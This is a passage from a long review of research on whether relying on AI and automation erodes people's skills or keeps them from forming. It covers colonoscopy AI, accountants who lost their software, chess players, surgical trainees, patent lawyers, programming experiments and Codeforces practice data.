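Even if AI did cause the fall, skill decay is an unlikely explanation. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The doctors had also kept practising, with 648 diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In the Honeywell study, airline pilots who had not flown for 6 to 12 months still did most things well.

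Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marker might keep waiting for it when the AI is unavailable. The harm to patients would be the same, but a habit might be much quicker to correct than a lost skill.

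Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal that reuses the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. By this they mean that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. But the Polish centres already had regular days without AI because of the trial. If AI did cause the fall in detection, those days didn't prevent it. Working without the tool may not be enough unless doctors treat it as practice and find out what they missed.

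In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine". They did not defend the comparison in detail, but their original paper had already listed the patient mix, the missing withdrawal times and the small number of doctors as limitations. The reply also cites *Flying the Needles* as evidence of a similar effect in aviation, although that experiment did not isolate the effect of automation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning and AI, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the original study by Budzyń and colleagues.

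### Does detection recover?

The study that comes closest to testing skill recovery was done in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate, because doctors judge the size by eye and no laboratory confirms what the polyp is.

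| Phase | Experienced doctors | Less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After AI was removed | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and the remaining gain almost disappeared after adjustment. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish one (0.69), but not a smaller one.

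Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They didn't measure unaided detection during the AI phase, so their study can't show whether it dipped and then recovered or never dipped at all. Most doctors did around 100 colonoscopies or more in the last phase, so a bad first week would barely show in the average. Dependence was also less likely if the doctors paid little attention to the AI, which gave the experienced ones no benefit and had a sound signal that some participants found disturbing.

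The lack of change among the less experienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors early in their careers might normally improve in that time. If so, the lack of change could mean that they failed to gain skill they otherwise would have. But earlier research cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainees' detection stops rising after about 300 colonoscopies, and if that applies here, these doctors had little left to gain. Only a comparison with a group that trained without AI could settle the question. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

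A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but warned that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included none.

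Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. And the patient groups may have been less alike than the matching suggests. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter proposes that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But if the rooms received different patients, the study is weaker evidence for or against skill loss.

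The Polish finding is therefore a warning that nobody has yet confirmed. A direct test of recovery would also have to measure doctors' detection rates without AI, during the months when they normally use it and several times after they lose access to it.

### Accountants who lost their software

While the doctors had AI for a few months and worked without it on many days, a group of accountants in Finland relied on automation for more than a decade without such breaks. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied the IT services company where they worked, which had almost 1,000 employees and which the study called AccComp. The accountants used specialised software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, that a company keeps for years. The software calculated depreciation, which spreads the cost of each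 asset over its useful life, and handled the related reports. It was rule-based automation, not AI.

In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced both the software and the general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate this work. The accountants now had to calculate depreciation themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and found that they had lost some of their expertise. The paper distinguishes knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. For example, an accountant may understand the purpose of writing off an asset without being able to carry out the write-off. AccComp's accountants had to relearn how to do the work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), which quotes Rinta-Kahila, reports that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

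Nobody had noticed the loss of skill because the accountants had not had to work without the software. It produced the figures every month, and correct figures made the accountants look competent. Pilots at least have to fly by hand in an annual check. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study of what appears to be the same company, explains the loss as a loop. People who rely on a system that works well become complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, make less effort to maintain their own skills, and check its results less carefully. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". As people's skills decline, they rely on the system even more. Managers go through a similar process, so the organisation has no reason to look for a problem.

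The accountants had to relearn their skills on real work, with a heavier workload and no equivalent of a flight simulator. They thought mistakes were likely, and an accountant can be legally responsible for errors in tax reporting. *AI and skillsets* (UQ SchoolsNet, 2024) reports that clients suffered too. The company did have time to recover, because depreciation work is not an emergency. Accountants can look up a rule, ask a colleague or redo a spreadsheet, but a pilot can't do anything similar in the first minute after the autopilot disconnects.

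The accounting case is better evidence of skill decay than the Polish study in one respect, because the accountants had years to forget and described forgetting in their own words. But it rests on 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the software's developer. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old software, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. They resented losing it, which may have influenced what they said. The researchers had no test scores from before or after, so the case can't show how much skill anyone lost or how much their earlier learning sped up relearning.

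Some of the trouble would have arisen even if the accountants had lost no skill, because calculating depreciation by hand is slower than using software. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates this effect from skill loss. It uses "tool-removal cost" to mean the difference between a person's performance with and without the tool at a given moment, which can be large even for someone who has forgotten nothing. Budzyń and colleagues avoided mixing the two effects by comparing unaided work before and after the tool was introduced, which the accounting study could not do.

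### A call centre and chess players

The same comparison in a call centre gave the opposite result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer service agents who answered questions by text chat with help from a generative AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises their finding that when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The assistant had raised productivity most among new and less skilled agents.

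Outages are a useful test because they come without warning. The agents couldn't prepare, so their performance is close to what an employer would see in a real takeover. The result is strong evidence against a large loss of speed. It is weaker evidence of how much the AI taught them, because agents usually get faster with experience and might have improved somewhat without the AI. Speed is also a poor measure of whether customers got good answers. During a short outage, agents may still remember the AI's recent suggestions, which might not be true after a month without it.

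Chess has a much longer record. Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, according to Yao. An 11-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%, which is small in any one game but adds up if the gains continue for several years. Lower-rated players gained most, while those at world-champion level did not improve.

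Players may not use computers in tournaments, so the ratings measure unaided performance. They also know in advance that they will have to play without help, which gives them a reason to train in a way that builds their own skill, whereas the accountants had no such reason until their software was gone.

### Surgical trainees who lost their place

In robotic surgery, trainees lost practice, while the surgeons using the machine did not. Beane's 2019 study found that controlling the instruments from a console gave the expert surgeon command of the whole procedure. The expert then had less need of trainees, who had learned by taking part in operations. As Yao describes it, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn on their own.

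This is failed acquisition, which a test of experienced surgeons wouldn't detect. The expert got as much practice as before, perhaps more, and the hospital could see that operations were going well. The harm falls on the next generation of surgeons and may not be visible until the experts retire. The trainees Beane studied also had little control over how much they practiced. A junior accountant can decide to do a calculation by hand, but a trainee surgeon can't take over an operation without the consent of the surgeon in charge.

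### Whether the tool replaced the practice

Yao's distinction between tools that substitute for practice and tools that complement it explains most of these cases. A substitute does the work that would have exercised the skill, while a complement leaves that work to the person and provides better opponents, hints or feedback.

| Case | What the tool did | What the person still did | Unaided performance |
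|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | Calculated and reported | Used the results | Worse, by their own account |
| Surgical trainees | Let one expert control the operation | Took less part | Usual training stopped working |
| Call-centre agents | Suggested replies | Dealt with the customer | Faster than before |
| Chess players | Supplied an opponent | Chose every move | Better |
| Polish doctors | Marked possible polyps | Examined the bowel, often without AI | Worse, cause disputed |
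| Norwegian doctors | Marked possible polyps | Examined the bowel | No significant change |

A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player gets more practice at choosing moves, whereas the accounting software replaced the accountant. The call-centre assistant falls between the two. It did part of the agents' work by drafting what they might say, yet they seem to have learned from it. But in Volz and Dorneich's flight-planning experiment, people who saw the computer's answers did not keep their ability to calculate them.

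The difference may lie in what each tool showed its users. A suggested reply is an example of what the agent has to produce. An agent who reads it, sends it and sees the customer's response can use the same explanation the next day. A depreciation or fuel figure is only a result, and someone can look at hundreds of them without learning the method. If that is right, a tool that shows its working should do less harm than one that only gives answers, provided people read the working. None of these studies tested this directly.

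Colonoscopy doesn't fit the distinction well, because the same on-screen marker can teach a doctor what a subtle polyp looks like or save the doctor from having to search. A trainee who looks carefully before the marker appears might learn from it, while an expert who waits for it might rely on it instead of searching. That could be one reason the studies disagree, although differences between their patients and methods are enough to explain the disagreement.

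Experience also mattered, with beginners gaining most in the call centre and weaker players gaining most in chess. An expert has less to learn from a tool and more skill to lose by relying on it. But beginners don't always benefit more. The surgical trainees did worst of all in their hospitals, and in a trial of patent lawyers that Yao cites, only the senior lawyers did better than a control group once the AI was gone. A beginner can learn a great deal from a tool, but may learn almost nothing if it replaces their practice.

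## Experiments that test programmers and others after AI help ends

A coding assistant can explain code or write it, so it can either help programmers practise or replace their practice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn when they have an assistant. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. The company had little commercial reason to hope for the result they got.

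### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

The 52 developers in the experiment wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program keeps several operations going at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 to work with AI and 26 without it. Both groups got written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if they asked for one.

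The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on debugging, code reading and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing so that mistakes in syntax, which is easy to look up, wouldn't affect the scores.

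The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. People often quote the gap as "17%", but it is 17 percentage points. Relative to the group without AI, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The raw scores in the paper give a slightly smaller gap:

4.15 points ÷ 27 points ≈ 15.4 percentage points

The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and a gap that large had a 1% probability of arising by chance. Each group had only 26 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. A pilot study with 20 people had found an even larger gap.

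The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time they might have saved. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The AI group therefore got through at least as much of the material but knew less about it.

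The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting the keyword that makes a program wait for an asynchronous function. Someone who has tracked down that error is likely to recognise it in a quiz. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, and they didn't vary the number of errors experimentally.

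The paper's discussion refers to an "erosion" of skills, but no participant knew the Trio library beforehand, so the result is a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. Developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including seven years or more. It is harder to judge how much the gap matters at work, because the quiz came straight after about half an hour with Trio and participants received $150 regardless of how much they learned. A developer who needed Trio for a job would use it again the next day and might catch up.

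### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
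| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the three high-scoring groups averaged 69%, about the same as developers who had no AI, and the three low-scoring groups averaged 33%. Half of the AI group's members therefore accounted for nearly all of its shortfall. Learning added little time, since the people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything.

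The participants chose how to use the assistant, and their choice probably depended on what they already knew, so these results don't establish that programmers can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. A developer who understands asynchronous programming well can ask precise questions about concepts and would also do well on the quiz without any help. Someone who pastes in one error message after another may already be lost. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

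Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same. This comparison suggests that thinking matters more than time spent typing.

The assistant in this experiment only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm because they require even less of the programmer. The low scores of participants who handed all the work to the assistant fit that prediction, but the experiment didn't test it. Agents have since become the usual way for professionals to work with AI.

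### Students tested again after two days

A single quiz can't show whether people who used AI learned less or learned as much but forgot it sooner. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave students the same quiz twice. At the University of New South Wales, 55 computer science students near the start of their degree had 30 minutes to write three short functions in C. Twenty-nine students could use ChatGPT, and the other 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off. All the students then answered ten questions about the tasks from memory, and answered them again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

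| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

The students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. Over the next two days, their recall fell by two percentage points and the other students' fell by one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the gap was there from the start and hardly grew, it suggests that the ChatGPT students learned less in the first place, not that they forgot faster.

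This is limited evidence about forgetting. Neither group forgot much in 48 hours, so there was little forgetting to compare, and the first quiz may have helped everyone remember the answers for the second. The studies of skill decay that Tatel collected found large losses after months, and AI users might still forget faster over that long.

The students with ChatGPT also spent a third less time on the tasks, and about half as much on the hardest one. Bergh and Vassar can't tell whether the students remembered less because they thought less or because they saw the material for less time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two groups took about the same time, so shorter exposure is unlikely to explain the gap there.

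Recall is also different from skill. The quiz mixed general programming questions with questions about the student's own solution, including one that asked for a line of the code they had submitted. Straight after the session, 85% of students without AI could reproduce a line accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Programmers rarely need to recite code, but someone who can't remember how a program works has to work it out again before finding a fault in it, much like Bainbridge's plant operators when they take over from automation.

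Fifteen of the students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. Another 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. One more student asked it to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints, but the conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task. The evidence on students is also mixed. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved beginners' Python code but made no significant difference to what the beginners retained, either immediately or a week later.

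### Giving up when the help disappears

Quizzes about a library or a set of exercises test new knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) instead tested adults on calculating with fractions, which most of them had learned at school. The AI group had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems. The assistant had each answer in advance, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to solve three more alone. They could skip any problem, and skipping or answering wrong did not affect their pay.

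In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group, which had no AI at any point, solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had removed everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that threshold without knowing any fractions. Exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members.

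Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment in which everyone took a short test before any AI was available. The researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude, and the two groups then lost similar shares of participants. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. That difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports lower persistence and performance in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, but the cleaner second experiment doesn't establish that AI made people give up more on fractions.

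The researchers also asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Second experiment | People | Solved without AI | Skipped | Change in problems solved since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |

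People who asked for answers did worst, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The people in the last row ignored the assistant, so it can't have improved their fractions, yet they scored 12 points higher than the control group. They were probably better at maths or more determined to begin with, even though the first test, which had only three easy problems, showed no significant difference. Many of those who asked for answers might also have scored below average if they had never seen the assistant, so the six-point gap between the randomly assigned groups is the safer estimate of AI's effect.

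The loss is unlikely to be skill decay, because people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Either the AI group had practised less during the session, or it had got used to instant answers and made less effort once they stopped. Osmani similarly suggested that the Polish doctors' habits had changed, not their skill. If reduced effort explains the loss, the effect could fade after a few more problems, but the participants had only three. Programmers dealing with a broken system also have much stronger reasons to keep trying than people who lose nothing by pressing "skip".

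### Changing the tool instead of the user

To find out whether the way people use AI affects what they learn, researchers have to assign them different ways of using it. Bastani and colleagues did this in 2025 with high-school mathematics students. According to Yao, students with a standard ChatGPT interface earned 48% higher grades in practice sessions but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints also earned higher practice grades, but their exam grades did not fall.

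The evidence that hints do less harm than answers is much better here than in the screen recordings, because the students didn't choose which version they got. The experiment also shows that grades on assisted work can mislead. The students whose practice grades rose by almost half later did worse on the exam than classmates who had practised alone, so a teacher looking at the practice grades would have thought the ordinary chatbot was a success. Because the students were still learning the material, their lower exam grades are another case of failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one.

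Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of AI help instead. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants solved some puzzles alone, worked on more for 20 minutes, and then solved puzzles alone again. During the 20 minutes, one group had no AI. The others could pay from their bonus to learn the position of one object at a time, at either a low price or almost twice that.

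Because Wu and colleagues tested everyone before and after, the effect can be calculated as a difference between two changes. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32:

effect of cheap help = 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63 objects a minute

All three groups improved, so no group lost skill on average. The people with cheap help seem to have improved about a third less than they would have without it, which is again a failure to gain skill. The statistical evidence for this is weak, because the difference passes only a lenient test that looks for an effect in one direction and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. Final accuracy was the same in all three groups, but the people with cheap help were slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for those without AI.

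Wu and colleagues also found that how often people asked for help did little to predict how much they improved, after controlling for starting ability and how long each person worked alone before asking. People who spent more of their time on independent work improved more. Participants chose how much to work independently, so this finding has the same weakness as the tables above. It still suggests a simple rule that an experiment could test, which is to give people the answer only after they have tried.

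### Three months with patent lawyers

Apart from the mathematics classes, these experiments each lasted about an hour. The longest test of professionals, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the AI group would have a specialised drafting tool for the experimental tasks and their daily work, while the control group would work in the traditional way.

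The lawyers wrote better patent drafts while they had AI. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that independent attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had used AI rated the AI-assisted drafts 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, improved most.

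After 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed and marked up a patent without AI. Seniors who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors in the control group. AI had helped juniors most while they had it, but in this test they did no better on average than juniors who had never had it. Both comparisons come from a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The newsletter The Signal puts the advantage for all lawyers together at 0.32.

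The juniors' scores were also more spread out than those of juniors in the control group, with more good results and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, and that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn anything lasting from AI. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The warning may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of them in the control group. One or two unusual people among those seven could change both the group's average and its spread.

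The result for seniors matters more for the comparison with pilots. They were experienced people who already had the skill, and after three months of using AI in their daily work, they did better on an unaided test than colleagues who hadn't used it. If deskilling were rapid, they should have done worse. However, the test asked them to review a patent rather than draft one from scratch. A lawyer who drafts with AI spends more of the day checking and correcting text, so the seniors may have had extra practice at what the test measured. Their ability to draft alone could have declined without affecting their scores. Similarly, programmers who direct agents might improve on a test of code review but do worse on a test of debugging or design.

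A third of the lawyers didn't finish the study. If those who benefited least from the tool were the most likely to leave the AI group, the results would overstate its benefit. Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool, and six of the seven authors work there.

### A trial that found no harm

The largest of these experiments found no loss. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. The whole experiment took about 20 minutes. Some participants, chosen at random, had an assistant running GPT-4.1.

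AI improved the replies of people with less education by 1.24 standard deviations and those of people with more education by 0.83. Everyone then had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the material without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

This seems to contradict Bergh and Vassar, whose students remembered less after using AI. Payment may explain part of the difference. Cruces and colleagues told participants beforehand that their reward depended on both the task and the follow-up questions, which gave them a reason to read what the assistant wrote. The content of the follow-up also helps explain the difference, because it covered the same business problem and participants could do well by repeating the assistant's diagnosis. Someone who would never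 have found the cause alone gains from being told it, but may be no better at diagnosing the next problem. Cruces and colleagues say that the follow-up is not a general test of skill formation.

Heavy users of the assistant did much better in the follow-up only if they had put sustained effort into the task. Those who made little effort still produced good replies while they had AI. The participants again chose how hard to work, but the pattern agrees with the experiments on programmers, fractions and puzzles.

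When performance falls after AI is removed, researchers can easily mistake the loss of AI's help for harm from using it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but not after it was removed. Their performance fell sharply, but they had never been able to do the work unaided. AI users did worse than a control group that never had AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment and Bastani and colleagues' exam, but the Argentine participants and the senior lawyers did not.

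### No test of experienced programmers' existing skills

No published experiment appears to have measured experienced programmers' unaided skill before and after some of them used AI for months. None seems to have followed programmers after they stopped using AI to see how quickly they recover. In a November 2026 review, Yao says the randomised experiments on learning with AI lasted from single sessions to months, and the one on professional programmers is Shen and Tamkin's. The claim that years of AI use erode programmers' skills is therefore untested.

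None of the closest studies tested experienced programmers on a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin tested experienced programmers, but on a library they had never used. Autor and colleagues tested experienced people on an existing skill after three months, but those people were lawyers. Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited by Cruces and colleagues, studied what happened on GitHub when Italy banned ChatGPT, and found that the productivity gap between more and less experienced users widened in favour of the experienced ones. Less experienced programmers may have become dependent on ChatGPT, or they may only have been getting more help from it than experienced ones. The study had no test of skill that could distinguish between these explanations.

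One obstacle to a proper experiment is finding people who will go without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure people complied. They needed compliance for only about an hour, while a study of skill decay would need it for months from professionals, most of whom use agents every week.

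The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose six months with agents lowered unaided debugging by 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the effect in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the number of programmers needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

Testing the same people at the start would reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.7, about half as many would be enough, or 200 in each group. That is still nearly eight times the size of Shen and Tamkin's groups. A study with 26 people in each group would usually miss a loss of 0.2, so it would not be reassuring if a trial that small found no loss.

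Recovery would be easier to study, because nobody would have to avoid AI for long. A company could choose some of its agent users at random, have them debug without agents for a month, and test them on new faults on the first morning, after a week and at the end. The first test would measure how well they cope when they first have to take over from the agents, and the later tests would measure how fast they relearn. The colleagues who kept their agents would have to take the same tests without them, because people also improve at a test by repeating it.

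## Programming records and developers' own accounts

Experiments on programmers have lasted only about an hour, so evidence about longer periods has to come from records of their work and from their own accounts. Competitive programming, in which people solve algorithm problems under a time limit, provides some of the most useful records because its top contests ban AI.

### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

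Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can practise on its problems and enter its contests, and users' ratings rise or fall with their contest results, much as in chess. Nobody supervises the practice or the contests. Codeforces has prohibited AI in contests since September 2024 but can't check whether users comply.

About a quarter of these users had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for individuals. Finalists normally work under supervision, without their own devices or outside help. They first have to qualify through rounds that also ban AI.

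Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from the programs that users submitted during practice. People working without AI often need several attempts, fixing bugs after each failure. Someone who submits an AI's solution is more likely to succeed the first time, but if it fails, they may not be able to fix it quickly because they didn't write it. Yao therefore combined three signs of AI use into one score: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure.

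It is uncertain how well the score measures AI use. Practice moved towards the pattern, most of all among people who entered their first rated contest after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, in June 2021. But the change didn't clearly begin with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. People who had started in the two and a half years before Copilot solved problems at the first attempt just as often, at the same stage of their careers, as those who started after it. The newest users also differed most from the oldest on fairly hard problems and not at all on the easiest, where AI was most likely to be right first time. A gradual change in how people practise could explain all this without AI. However, better programmers showed the pattern slightly less before AI tools existed, so the score doesn't simply measure skill.

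The main analysis covers the 6,690 users who practised enough after ChatGPT's release. Among those who never reached the ICPC or IOI finals, each extra unit on the score went with a rating gain 12.24 points smaller. One standard deviation was 1.48 units:

12.24 × 1.48 ≈ 18 rating points

These users gained 287 points on average, so the shortfall was about 6% of the average gain. By the standard chess rating formula, an 18-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 52.6%. People with a strong AI-style pattern still improved, but more slowly. Yao calls the shortfall "erosion" but defines it as skill that failed to form, so it is not skill decay.

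The shortfall was largest among the newest users, at 23 points per unit. It was 11 points for those who had started between 2019 and mid-2021, and 4 for those who had started between 2015 and 2018. The longest-standing users most resemble the experienced programmers the experiments left out, and their shortfall could easily be due to chance, which is slightly reassuring about skill decay. But established users didn't change how they practised when ChatGPT came out, so many of them may not have been using it for practice.

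Among users who had reached the ICPC or IOI finals, the shortfall was about 2 points per unit, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between finalists and other users was barely significant (p = 0.048) and depends on who is included in the analysis. The analysis left out 43% of the finalists and 34% of the others, mostly because they had practised too little. When Yao included less active users, a stronger AI-style pattern was associated with significantly smaller gains among finalists too.

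The ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided performance, since users could have had AI help during the contests. The ICPC finals avoid this problem. Yao measured how far the practice of contestants in the 2023 to 2025 finals had moved towards the AI-style pattern since before ChatGPT, and compared this shift with the number of problems their teams solved. Among contestants who had started after Copilot's launch, a shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Among the longest-standing contestants, a larger shift was associated with slightly lower scores, and the difference between the two groups is significant (p = 0.028).

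The ICPC result comes from only 67 people, each of whom shared a score with two teammates. It was no longer significant when Yao included contestants who had practised less. The IOI scores pointed in the same direction but varied too widely to add much support.

### How selection could produce both results

Yao argues that the same pattern can come from people who use AI as a substitute for practice and from people who use it as a complement. Both groups use Codeforces, but those who replace practice with AI are unlikely to get through qualifying rounds that ban AI.

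An invented example shows how this could make the relationship change direction. Suppose 100 users with little AI-style practice each gain 290 rating points. Of another 100 with a lot of it, 70 let AI do the work and gain 200 points, while 30 use it for hints and gain 330:

average gain with a lot of AI-style practice = (70 × 200 + 30 × 330) ÷ 100 = 239

Across all 200 users, AI-style practice is associated with a gain 51 points smaller. If the qualifying rounds excluded everyone who gained less than 250 points, the 70 would be removed, and AI-style practice would be associated with a gain 40 points larger among the remaining users, even though nobody's skill had changed.

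Selection could also produce both results even if AI had no effect. Some users may lose interest and stop retrying failed problems, so they would show more of the AI-style pattern, improve slowly and never qualify. Among the determined people who do qualify, a rising share of first-attempt solutions might mean only that they are getting better. When Yao adjusted for how much each person practised, the gap between finalists and other users stayed about the same. The ICPC result also remained when Yao adjusted for how much each contestant's rating had risen. These checks make the alternatives less likely but can't establish what anyone used AI for.

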